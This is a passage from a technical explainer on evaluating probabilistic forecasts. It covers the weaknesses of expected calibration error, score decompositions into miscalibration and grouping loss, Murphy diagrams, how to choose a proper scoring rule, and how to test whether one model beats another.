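Machine-learning researchers most often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin i) × |average confidence in bin i − accuracy in bin i|.

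On the ten days, the forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2 has a confidence of 0.8 and is right on eight days, so the ECE is 0. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so the ECE is also 0. The forecaster who says 1 and 0 has an ECE of 0.2. ECE therefore ranks the best forecaster and the uninformative one equally, and ranks the forecaster whose Brier score is between theirs below both. Anyone who always states the base rate gets an ECE of 0, because their confidence equals their accuracy.

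ECE is not a proper score, because it compares averages over a bin instead of penalizing each prediction separately. If a bin contains a single yes-or-no prediction, the gap in that bin is 1 − q(y), the linear penalty that rewards claiming certainty. In larger bins this incentive weakens, but predicting the true probabilities still scores the same as always predicting the base rate. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) adds that an average of absolute gaps does not match the miscalibration term of a proper score, so the two can measure different aspects of calibration.

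ECE can also be zero for a badly calibrated model, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 88 percent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 82 percent of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

ECE also measures calibration only for the top answer. Suppose a medical model gives probabilities of 0.6 to a benign growth, 0.3 to a slow cancer and 0.1 to an aggressive one, but the actual frequencies among patients with this forecast are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The ECE is zero, although the model understates the risk of aggressive cancer by a factor of three. The Brier miscalibration, summed over the three diagnoses, is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

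Gruber and Buettner (2022) prove in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that, for any model that can output every possible distribution over n classes, there is a data distribution for which the ECE is zero but the root-mean-square distance between q and c is at least √(0.99 − 1/n). With ten classes, this lower bound is 0.94, out of a largest possible distance of 1.41. Several refinements of ECE have the same weakness, including one that checks each class separately.

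With a small test set, the estimated ECE is usually too high. If a calibrated forecaster says 0.8 five times, the observed frequency is 80 percent only when exactly four of the five predictions come true. The expected gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.13 with five predictions and 0.014 with 500, although the true gap is zero. Gruber and Buettner show that this bias changes faster with the size of the test set when the model is well calibrated. Comparing two models' ECEs can therefore mislead if their test sets differ in size, and so can estimating how much a correction improved one model.

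### Estimating the parts from data

Murphy's formula works directly when a forecaster uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10 percent. Most models almost never repeat a forecast exactly, so evaluators have traditionally put similar forecasts in the same bin. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that the results can depend heavily on the number of bins. It plots the observed frequency of rain against the forecast probability for 86 daily forecasts at Niamey in Niger, and the curves for 9, 10 and 11 equal bins differ drastically.

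They recommend isotonic regression instead, which assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by increasing forecast and starts with each case in its own group. If a group has a higher event frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until no such pair remains. Each case's recalibrated probability is the event frequency of its final group.

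Suppose five forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average Brier score is 0.172 for the original forecasts, 0.100 for the recalibrated ones, and 0.240 for the base rate of 0.6. Subtracting these scores gives the three parts:

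- miscalibration = 0.172 − 0.100 = 0.072
- discrimination = 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140
- uncertainty = 0.240.

The same subtraction works for any proper score. The estimates of miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, and the parts always add up to the average score. In simulations, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning method that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried, at every sample size. But isotonic regression depends on the assumption that higher forecasts mean higher frequencies. For the backwards forecaster who says 0.2 and 0.8, it merges all ten days and gives a miscalibration of 0.27 and a discrimination of 0, instead of 0.36 and 0.09.

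The results for Niamey show why the split is useful.

| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Past climate records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

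The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' system, which the researchers call world-leading, has a score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the observed frequency of rain. The system distinguishes wet days from dry ones better than past climate records do, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. When it gave rain a chance between 40 and 81 percent, rain followed 48 percent of the time. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination.

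Subtracting the miscalibration suggests that relabelling the original forecasts could have lowered the score to 0.200. That figure is too optimistic because the relabelling was graded on the same 86 outcomes used to fit it. In the five-case example, isotonic regression assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 from only one or two outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting the score of the observed data this way generally overestimates what recalibration could achieve. *Proper Calibeating* shows that, under every proper score, dividing the groups more finely, even at random, never raises the refinement term computed from the data. Grading the relabelling on new cases avoids this bias, as it does for any fitted model.

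### Calibration errors from proper scores

Gruber and Buettner propose measuring miscalibration by E[d(q,c)], where d is the discrepancy of a proper score, and call this a "proper calibration error". If the score is strictly proper, the error is zero only if the model's whole distribution is calibrated, so it would detect the understated risk of aggressive cancer. The definition also applies to numerical forecasts.

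However, c is unknown, and in general no unbiased estimate of E[H(c)] exists. Gruber and Buettner therefore use an upper bound on the miscalibration, which is the expected score minus the entropy's lowest possible value. For the Brier score that value is zero, so the bound is the score itself. This bound can be loose, since the forecaster who says 1 and 0 has a Brier score of 0.20 but a miscalibration of only 0.04.

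An improvement in calibration is easier to measure than calibration itself. If a correction never gives two different forecasts the same new value, it keeps the same cases grouped together, so discrimination and uncertainty don't change. Any drop in the expected score is then a drop in miscalibration. For example, if events forecast at 1 and 0 occur 80% and 20% of the time, changing the forecasts to 0.8 and 0.2 removes all the miscalibration and lowers the expected Brier score by 0.04. An evaluator can estimate this drop without bias by comparing average scores before and after the correction.

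In tests on image classifiers, the researchers measured how much a correction improved calibration by the change in the square root of the Brier score, which was stable at all test set sizes. Estimates from ECE and similar measures varied with test set size, and on small test sets some wrongly showed calibration getting worse after the correction. The researchers also corrected a property price model, using the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Early in training, the model's squared errors averaged about 11 times its predicted variance before the correction and 0.82 times after it.

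Berta and colleagues estimate miscalibration by fitting a simple correction to the forecasts and recording how much it lowers the score. For neural networks they use temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log probabilities by one number and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. A multiplier of about 0.30 turns 0.99 into 0.8. No positive multiplier changes a forecast of 1, so this method would find no miscalibration in the forecaster who says 1 and 0. A more flexible correction can detect more kinds of miscalibration but is more likely to fit noise. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) adds a general estimator of proper calibration errors for classifiers and a way to compare rival estimators of squared calibration error.

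### Calibrated forecasts that are wrong about each case

Suppose a radar could have shown in advance which four of the five wetter days would be wet. Given the radar, the true probability was 1 on those four days and 0 on the other. A forecaster who said 0.8 every time was perfectly calibrated, even though 0.8 differed from the true probability on all five days.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate this error from miscalibration. Let p be the reference distribution for each case, given all the inputs available to the model. Then

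expected score = E[d(q,c)] + E[d(c,p)] + E[H(p)].

The middle term is the grouping loss, the penalty for giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. Under the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. Under the log score, it is the information about the outcome that is in the inputs but not in the forecast. The first two terms, miscalibration and grouping loss, add up to the model's average discrepancy from the reference distribution.

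For the forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2, the Brier score of 0.16 is all grouping loss if a radar could have shown in advance whether it would rain each day. The score is all dispersion if the chance of rain was 0.8 on each wetter day and 0.2 on each drier one. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both situations, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish them. Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss, because it gives the same new value to all cases with the same forecast. To reduce it, the model has to use more of the information in its inputs.

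Combining models is one way to do this, but it can spoil calibration. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each give a probability of rain of either 0.8 or 0.2, and their errors are independent on wet days and on dry days. When both say 0.8, the odds of rain are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the average of their forecasts is still 0.8. The averaged forecast is underconfident, with a miscalibration of 0.014, but its expected Brier score of 0.131 is better than the 0.16 for either forecaster alone.

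The opposite trade-off appears in decision trees, which sort cases into groups and use each group's outcome frequency in the training data as the forecast. In an example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a tree with a single group has no miscalibration and a grouping loss of 0.15. Another tree lowers the grouping loss to 0.12 but has a miscalibration of 0.29, so its expected score is worse (0.75 against 0.5). Smaller groups tend to contain more similar cases, but they provide fewer outcomes for estimating each frequency.

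Some conditions are stronger than calibration but weaker than requiring the forecast to match the true probability in every case. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes them by requiring c = q within each category of some extra variable. If the variable is a patient's sex, the forecasts must be calibrated for women and for men separately. If the variable includes all the inputs, the forecast must match the true probability in every case.

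### Measuring the grouping loss

The true probability for a single case is normally unknown, so estimates of the grouping loss rely on averages over similar cases. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023) take cases with similar forecasts, divide them into regions according to their inputs, and compare outcome frequencies between regions. If a model predicts 0.5 for two kinds of message, and 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other are hate speech, the estimated grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The method misses differences within regions, so it captures only part of the loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a stronger model's predictions in place of p, but the estimate is then only as good as that model.

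*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much grouping loss can harm decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so it is best to act when the probability is at least one half. In the example above, someone who relies on the forecast of 0.5 is right half the time, while someone who knows the two true probabilities is right 90 percent of the time. Grouping loss therefore reduces the average value of a decision by 0.4. If the forecast is 0.8 and the true probabilities are 0.6 and 1, grouping loss has no effect on decisions, because all three probabilities are above one half. Grouping loss matters most when the calibrated forecast is close to the threshold for acting.

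They tested these calculations on six pre-trained language models and 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the harm from miscalibration explained 88 percent of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. ECE and three other calibration errors predicted this improvement very poorly, since a miscalibrated forecast does no harm if it falls on the right side of the threshold. Their estimate of the harm from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in how much further training improved decisions beyond recalibration. Calibration errors, the Brier score and a standard measure of ranking quality each explained at most a tenth of that variation.

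More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take this as a sign that recalibration had reached its limit. Retraining the model's last layer improved decisions further, as did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's forecasts, but the slowest of these methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within each region took less computing time but improved decisions less.

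## When do proper scores rank models differently, and how should one choose?

A model that reports the true probabilities has the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, but these rules can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose an event has probability 0.9, and two models give it 0.99 and 0.78. In expectation, the Brier score favors the first model because 0.99 is closer to 0.9, while the log score favors the second because it heavily penalizes a forecast of 0.99 when the event doesn't happen.

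| Model's probability | Brier discrepancy | Log discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.144 |
| 0.78 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The Brier score ranks the forecast of 0.99 above 0.78 because 0.99 is closer to the true probability of 0.9. The log score ranks 0.78 higher because the 0.99 forecast gives the event a 0.01 probability of not happening, a tenth of the true value of 0.10, whereas 0.78 overstates that probability by a factor of only 2.2. The expected scores themselves rank the models differently, so a larger test set only makes the disagreement clearer.

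Forecasts of numbers can show the same reversal. If the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and two models predict standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, their CRPS discrepancies are 0.046 and 0.092, but their log discrepancies are 0.81 and 0.32. The CRPS ranks the overconfident model above the underconfident one, and the log score reverses that order.

### Every proper score is a mixture of decisions

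For yes-or-no events, a result usually credited to Mark Schervish (1989) explains the disagreement. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, restate it and extend it to other kinds of forecast. Imagine that a protective measure costs θ and prevents a loss of 1 if the event happens. It is worth taking when the event's probability is above θ. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a person who relies on the forecast q loses

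- θ, if q is above θ and the event does not happen (needless protection)
- 1 − θ, if q is at most θ and the event happens (no protection)
- nothing otherwise.

Call this loss S_θ(q,y). Up to a term that depends only on the outcome, every proper score is a weighted average (or sum) of such losses over all thresholds:

S(q,y) = ∫ w(θ) S_θ(q,y) dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

The weight w(θ) is never negative. For a smooth score it is −H″(θ), the curvature of the entropy curve. The Brier score has w(θ) = 2 at every threshold, so if the event does not happen, the loss for a forecast q is the integral of 2θ from 0 to q, which is q². The log score has w(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. The umbrella score from earlier puts all its weight on the threshold 0.25.

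A model's probability q leads to a worse decision than the true probability p only if the threshold θ lies between them, and the expected loss from that mistake is |p − θ|. The discrepancy is therefore the integral of w(θ)|p − θ| over the thresholds between q and p. In the example, the 0.99 model causes mistakes at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99, and the 0.78 model at thresholds between 0.78 and 0.9. The Brier score weights both ranges equally. The log score's weight is about 6 at a threshold of 0.8 and 51 at 0.98, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

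If both models err on the same side of p, proper scores cannot rank them in opposite orders. When p is above 0.85, for example, a forecast of 0.85 leads to only some of the mistakes that a forecast of 0.78 leads to, so no proper score ranks it lower.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram, named by Ehm and colleagues after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each model's loss S_θ, averaged over many cases, against θ. If one model's curve never lies above another's, that model is at least as good under every proper score. If the curves cross, the models' ranking depends on the proper score used.

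In the ten-day example from the discussion of calibration, it rained on four of the five wetter days and one of the five drier ones. The table gives the average loss at four thresholds for three of the forecasters.

| Threshold θ | Says 0.8 and 0.2 | Always says 0.5 | Says 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

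The forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2 does at least as well as the other two at every threshold. The other two forecasters' curves cross at 0.2 and 0.8. Claiming certainty beats always saying 0.5 for people whose thresholds lie between those values, and does worse for everyone else. This is why the Brier score ranked the overconfident forecaster above the one who always says 0.5, and the log score did not. The Brier score is twice the area under each forecaster's curve, which gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.20, as before.

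The curves are straight lines between neighbouring forecast values, so an evaluator needs to check only finitely many thresholds. Ehm and colleagues prove similar results for predicted means and quantiles. For a mean, θ is the price of an investment that will return y. They also point out that checking every proper score is generally not feasible for whole distributions. Crossings in a small sample can also be due to chance. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, Barendse and Patton (2021) developed tests that cover a whole family of scores at once.

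### When all proper scores agree

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions that together guarantee agreement:

- One model's information includes all of the other's.
- Both models have the correct form for the information they use.
- Neither model contains errors from estimating its parameters on limited data.

Under these conditions, each model reports the true distribution given what it knows. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that the better-informed model has the lower expected score under every strictly proper score, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. The proof applies propriety to each possible state of the larger body of information. In each state, the true distribution given that information has a lower expected score than any other report, including the less-informed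 model's.

The same argument works if only the better-informed model is exact. Ehm and colleagues credit this extension to Tsyplakov, and *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates it with a simulation. Three forecasters reported the true distribution given low, moderate and high information. Two others had the high information but distorted it, one towards pessimism and one towards optimism. The CRPS and the log score both ranked the three exact forecasters by how much information they had, with the best-informed of them first overall. An improper linear score ranked the pessimist first.

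The Brier score and the log score can rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters differently when neither forecaster's information includes the other's. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann always says 0.8 or 0.2. Ben correctly says 0 or 1 on 30 percent of days and says 0.5 on the rest. Lower scores are better, so Ann ranks first on expected Brier score (0.16 to Ben's 0.175), but Ben ranks first on expected log score (0.485 to Ann's 0.500).

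Nested information is sufficient for one calibrated forecaster to beat another under every proper score, but it isn't necessary. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average entropy of its forecasts, so it also beats the other if this average is lower for every concave entropy function. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) proves a result of this kind for predicted means, which include the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

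Estimation error is the hardest problem to avoid in practice. One of Patton's simulations compared a crude rule that predicts no change with a correct model whose parameters were estimated from 100 observations. The crude rule ranked higher under squared error, but the correct model ranked higher under other proper scores for a mean that give more weight to thresholds far from zero. Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation made between 1982 and 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did better than a survey of professional forecasters, which did better than a survey of households. Scores that penalise errors in one direction more heavily changed this order, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

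### Tabular foundation models under several scores

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pre-trained on many tables. Given example rows from a new table, they predict one of its columns without further training. Several of them output a whole distribution for each number they predict, but the standard benchmarks grade only a single predicted value. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) grades 51 models, including older methods and fine-tuned variants, on 101 datasets. Each dataset has five splits, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per split. For each score, the paper averages the results over the splits, ranks the models within each dataset, and averages the ranks across datasets.

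The table shows some of the mean ranks from September 2026 (lower is better). RMSE, the root-mean-square error, grades only the predicted mean.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Real-TabPFN v2.5 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Forest diffusion flow | 35.5 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
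| Mixture density network | 42.2 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

EXAONE Tabular leads in all three columns, though only narrowly on the CRPS. Further down, the order differs between columns. TabPFN v2.6 predicts means slightly better than Real-TabPFN v2.5 but ranks almost five places lower on the two distributional scores. Forest diffusion flow is well ahead of the mixture density network on RMSE, level with it on the CRPS and well behind it on the interval score.

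These reversals are only suggestive. The benchmark's significance test, which allows for all 1,275 pairs of models, requires mean ranks to differ by about 8.4. Neither reversed pair reaches that gap under any of the three scores. The rankings did stay similar when the researchers changed the maximum dataset size from 1,000 to 8,000 rows. They also cite a classification study by Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in which the correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15.

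A toy example in the companion paper, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), shows how such reversals arise. Five models predict a sine curve on the interval from −3 to 3, each giving a single value with certainty. The energy score penalizes such a forecast by the size of its error raised to a power β. One model is off by 0.1 everywhere, and another is perfect except on a stretch covering one fifteenth of the interval, where it is off by 2. With β = 0.2, their average penalties are 0.63 and 0.08, and the model with the rare large error ranks first of the five. With β = 2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.27, and it falls to fourth.

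### Matching the score to its use

If the loss for each action and outcome is known, the score can be the loss from acting on the forecast, by the construction described earlier. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends this and adds that evaluators should fix the score before they see the data, so that they can't choose one that favours the model they prefer. If the losses are only roughly known, one can spread the weight w(θ) over the plausible thresholds. For example, a hospital that would order a scan at a risk somewhere between 5 and 20 percent can put the weight on that range, because it has little reason to care whether a model predicts 70 or 90 percent.

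For numerical forecasts, the choice also depends on how much weight to give cases with different amounts of uncertainty. Because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome, the same relative error adds a larger penalty where outcomes are more dispersed. Suppose the standard deviation of the water level is 1 cm at a calm station and 10 cm at a tidal station. Model A forecasts twice the true standard deviation at the tidal station, model B forecasts four times the true standard deviation at the calm station, and both are otherwise correct. Averaged over the two stations, the CRPS discrepancy is 0.46 cm for A and 0.23 cm for B, so B ranks better even though its relative error is larger.

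David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed the scaled CRPS to correct this:

S(q,y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Dividing by the forecast's own spread removes the units, and the logarithm stops a model from gaining by overstating that spread. On this score, the discrepancies are 0.07 for A and 0.21 for B, so the order reverses. The correction is not always desirable. If every centimetre of error costs a port the same amount of money, the tidal station should count for more, as it does under the ordinary CRPS. The scaled version is also undefined for a forecast that states no uncertainty.

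A third consideration is which outcomes matter. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds x, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives some of them more weight:

S(q,y) = ∫ w(x)[F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

The weighted score is proper for any non-negative weight function w chosen in advance, and strictly proper if w is positive everywhere. An agency concerned with floods could set w(x) to 1 for river levels above 5 metres and 0 below, but the score would then not measure how well a model predicts lower levels.

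Such weights can change the ranking. Patton simulated 10,000 days of stock returns with a long tail of losses. One forecast was a normal distribution with a spread estimated from the previous 100 days, and the other was the empirical distribution of those 100 returns. The normal forecast had the better average score when the two tails were weighted equally or gains were weighted more heavily. When losses were weighted much more heavily, the empirical distribution scored better, because the normal distribution cannot represent the longer tail.

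### Grading only the disasters

Grading the models only on the days when a flood happened makes any proper score improper. Suppose floods occur on 10 of 1,000 days. One forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.01 every day, and another gives it 0.99 every day. On the 10 flood days alone, the second forecaster scores better, even though the first forecaster's probability matches how often floods occur.

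| Days graded | Brier score of 0.01 | Brier score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 flood days | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| All 1,000 days | 0.0099 | 0.97 |

The alarmist looks almost perfect when only flood days are scored, because the average then leaves out the 990 false alarms. More generally, multiplying a score by a weight v(y) that depends on the outcome changes the best report from p(y) to one proportional to v(y)p(y). If v is zero on days without a flood, the best report gives a flood probability 1. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) is named after this problem, in which forecasters who know that people will judge them by the disasters must choose between honesty and exaggeration.

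The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem because it includes all the days, so a model that gives a 0.99 chance of levels above 5 metres is penalised whenever the river stays low. Evaluators can also select cases using information that every forecaster had beforehand, such as an official storm warning, because the true distribution given that information is still the best report.

### What no score can reveal about the tails

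A model can have a nearly perfect average score and still give badly wrong probabilities for extreme outcomes. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a model puts 99.9 percent of its weight on that distribution and 0.1 percent on another in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The model gives values above 10 a probability of about 1 in 100,000, while the true probability is less than 1 in 10²³. Yet the CRPS discrepancy is below one millionth. The log discrepancy is at most about 0.001, because the mixture lowers the density by no more than 0.1 percent anywhere.

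If we swap the two distributions, so that the extreme outcomes are real and the model leaves them out, the CRPS discrepancy stays the same because it is symmetric. The log discrepancy becomes infinite, but an evaluator would probably not notice, because a test set of 10,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of containing any value above 10.

The same trick works with almost any tail, since one can always mix in a smaller amount of it. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved more generally that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts by properties of the extreme tail, such as how quickly probabilities fall towards zero, even if forecasters report their whole distributions. Landsgesell and colleagues accordingly warn that models with similar expected scores may have very different tails. Given enough cases, a score can still test the forecast probability of exceeding one fixed level,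 since that is a yes-or-no event. For levels beyond anything in the data, the evidence has to come from knowledge of the process, such as the physical limits on a river's flow.

### The log score or the decision's own loss?

Researchers often have to choose a score before anyone knows how people will use the model. The best argument for the log score as a default is that it gives substantial weight to every decision threshold. Its weight is never below 4, twice the Brier score's constant 2, so the Brier discrepancy is at most half the log discrepancy. A small Brier discrepancy does not guarantee a small log discrepancy. For example, the earlier forecast of 0.0001 for an event with probability 0.01 has a tiny Brier discrepancy. But someone who relied on it would refuse to pay a thousandth of the potential loss to prevent it, and would face an expected loss ten times the cost of prevention.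 *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also defends local scores such as the log score.

The weight that the log score puts on thresholds near 0 and 1 is also its main weakness as a default. In the opening example, thresholds above 0.95 account for 0.124 of the 0.99 model's log discrepancy of 0.144. For someone who never faces such thresholds, only the remaining 0.021 matters, so the 0.99 model is better than the 0.78 model, whose discrepancy is 0.050. A mislabelled example can also dominate the average log score.

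A score based on the decision measures what the user stands to lose, but it may be useless to anyone else. With a single threshold of 0.5, the 0.99 and 0.78 models both have zero discrepancy, as would a model that predicted 0.51.

Patton argues for announcing one specific score in advance, so that forecasters can fit their imperfect models to it, and warns that averaging over several measures can hide a model's advantage on the one that matters. Landsgesell and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report many scores. This suits benchmarks because a single score would impose one set of weights on users with different needs. A hospital or a port should instead choose a model by the loss from its own decision, preferably averaged over the range of thresholds it might face. The log score is a sensible default when the uses are unknown, the labels are reliable and errors in very small probabilities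 could do serious harm. For numerical models that produce only samples, the CRPS is more practical.

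## How are two models compared when only samples are available?

A test set usually has only one outcome per case, so an evaluator can calculate a model's average score but not how much of it is dispersion. An average Brier score of 0.21 could come from a perfect model that gave 0.7 to events with probability 0.7, or from a model that gave 0.54 to events that were certain to happen.

Comparing two models on the same cases avoids this problem because, as noted earlier, dispersion adds the same amount to both expected scores. If the models predict qᵢ and rᵢ for case i, whose reference distribution is pᵢ, the dispersion cancels from the average difference in scores,

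D = (1/n) Σ [S(qᵢ,yᵢ) − S(rᵢ,yᵢ)].

The expected value of D is the average of d(qᵢ,pᵢ) − d(rᵢ,pᵢ). D is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in discrepancy, even if each case has a different, unknown reference distribution.

The cancellation fails if the models are scored on different cases. Suppose one model forecasts fair coins perfectly, for an expected Brier score of 0.25, while another assigns probability 0.7 to events that occur with probability 0.9, for an expected score of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The second model has the better score only because its events are easier to predict.

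### How many outcomes are enough?

In the earlier example, the event had probability 0.7, and the models that gave it 0.6 and 0.9 had expected Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.25. The 0.9 model's score is 0.15 lower than the 0.6 model's when the event happens and 0.45 higher when it doesn't. The mean difference is 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.03, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.275, nine times as large.

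The standard error of D, the typical size of its random error, is the standard deviation divided by √n. A true mean difference of 0.03 equals two standard errors when n is about (2 × 0.275/0.03)², or 340 independent outcomes. Even with that many outcomes, the observed difference is less than two standard errors about half the time. An 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level requires about 660 outcomes.

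Scoring both models on the same cases also reduces the noise. If each model were scored on a separate set of events, all with probability 0.7, the difference between their average scores would reach two standard errors only after about 635 outcomes per model.

For two forecasts q and r of an event with probability p, the difference in Brier scores is (q − r)(q + r − 2y). Its mean and its standard deviation are both proportional to the gap between the forecasts, so the gap cancels from the sample size:

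n = 4p(1 − p)/(m − p)², where m = (q + r)/2.

The comparison amounts to testing whether p is above or below the midpoint m, which is 0.75 here. Comparing forecasts of 0.74 and 0.76 would take the same 340 outcomes, although their discrepancies differ by only 0.002.

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) derives this dividing line for any proper score. Under the log score, the line between 0.6 and 0.9 is at 0.774, which is farther from the true probability of 0.7, so about 155 outcomes are enough. In a real test set, the probabilities vary from case to case, and evaluators estimate the standard deviation from the observed differences.

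### Cases that depend on each other

These sample sizes assume independent cases. If a storm lasts three days and one model handles storms badly, its three poor scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 allows for this. It divides D by a standard error that includes the correlations between differences at different times:

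DM = D / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance with the differences k steps later. If the models are equally good on average and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose the differences on successive days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional day between them. V is then three times γ₀, and the example needs about 1,000 outcomes instead of 340. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the covariances, and Henzi and Ziegel warn that the choice of estimator can dramatically affect whether the test is valid.

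Dependence also arises when a model forecasts the same event repeatedly. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) tested language models on 230 events at several dates each, for a total of 797 forecasts. If the score differences within an event had a correlation of 0.8, those forecasts would carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. One remedy is to average the differences within each event and treat the event as the unit of analysis.

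### Checking the results as they arrive

Forecast outcomes often arrive one at a time, so an evaluator may keep testing and stop as soon as a difference looks significant. An ordinary test assumes that the data are analyzed once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra analysis is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the significance threshold. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests with a nominal error rate of 5 percent rejected a true null hypothesis up to 15 percent of the time when the evaluator could stop early.

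Their alternative works like a bet. Suppose the hypothesis is that the 0.9 model is at least as good as the 0.6 model under the Brier score, which is true if the event's probability is at least 0.75. A sceptic bets against it, starting with 1 unit of capital. The capital is multiplied by 1.2 each time the event fails to happen and by 0.933 each time it happens. If the probability is exactly 0.75, the expected factor is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1, and if it is higher, the sceptic loses money on average. So if the hypothesis is true, the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator can therefore check after every outcome and reject the hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20.

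The two factors are 0.3/0.25 and 0.7/0.75, the probability of each outcome if p is 0.7 divided by its probability if p is 0.75. They make the capital grow fastest when p is 0.7. Even then, the capital reaches 20 within 340 outcomes a little less than half the time, while an ordinary one-sided test after 340 outcomes would reject the hypothesis about 64 percent of the time. The test based on capital has lower power because it allows stopping at any moment.

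Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one model is at least as good as the other at every point in time. Rejecting it shows only that the first model was worse at some point. They recommend the test mainly for comparing a new method with an established one, where the new method must at least do better in some situations.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) tests which of two forecasters has been better on average so far. It also provides a confidence sequence, a series of intervals over time. With 95 percent probability, every interval contains the true average score difference up to its time. The main method needs a bounded score, so it works with the Brier score but not the log score, for which the paper offers alternatives. Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, the main method does not assume that conditions stay the same over time.

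One study compared the probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds, using 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The results favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards, which shows that it can take years of outcomes to tell two good forecasters apart when they are very similar.

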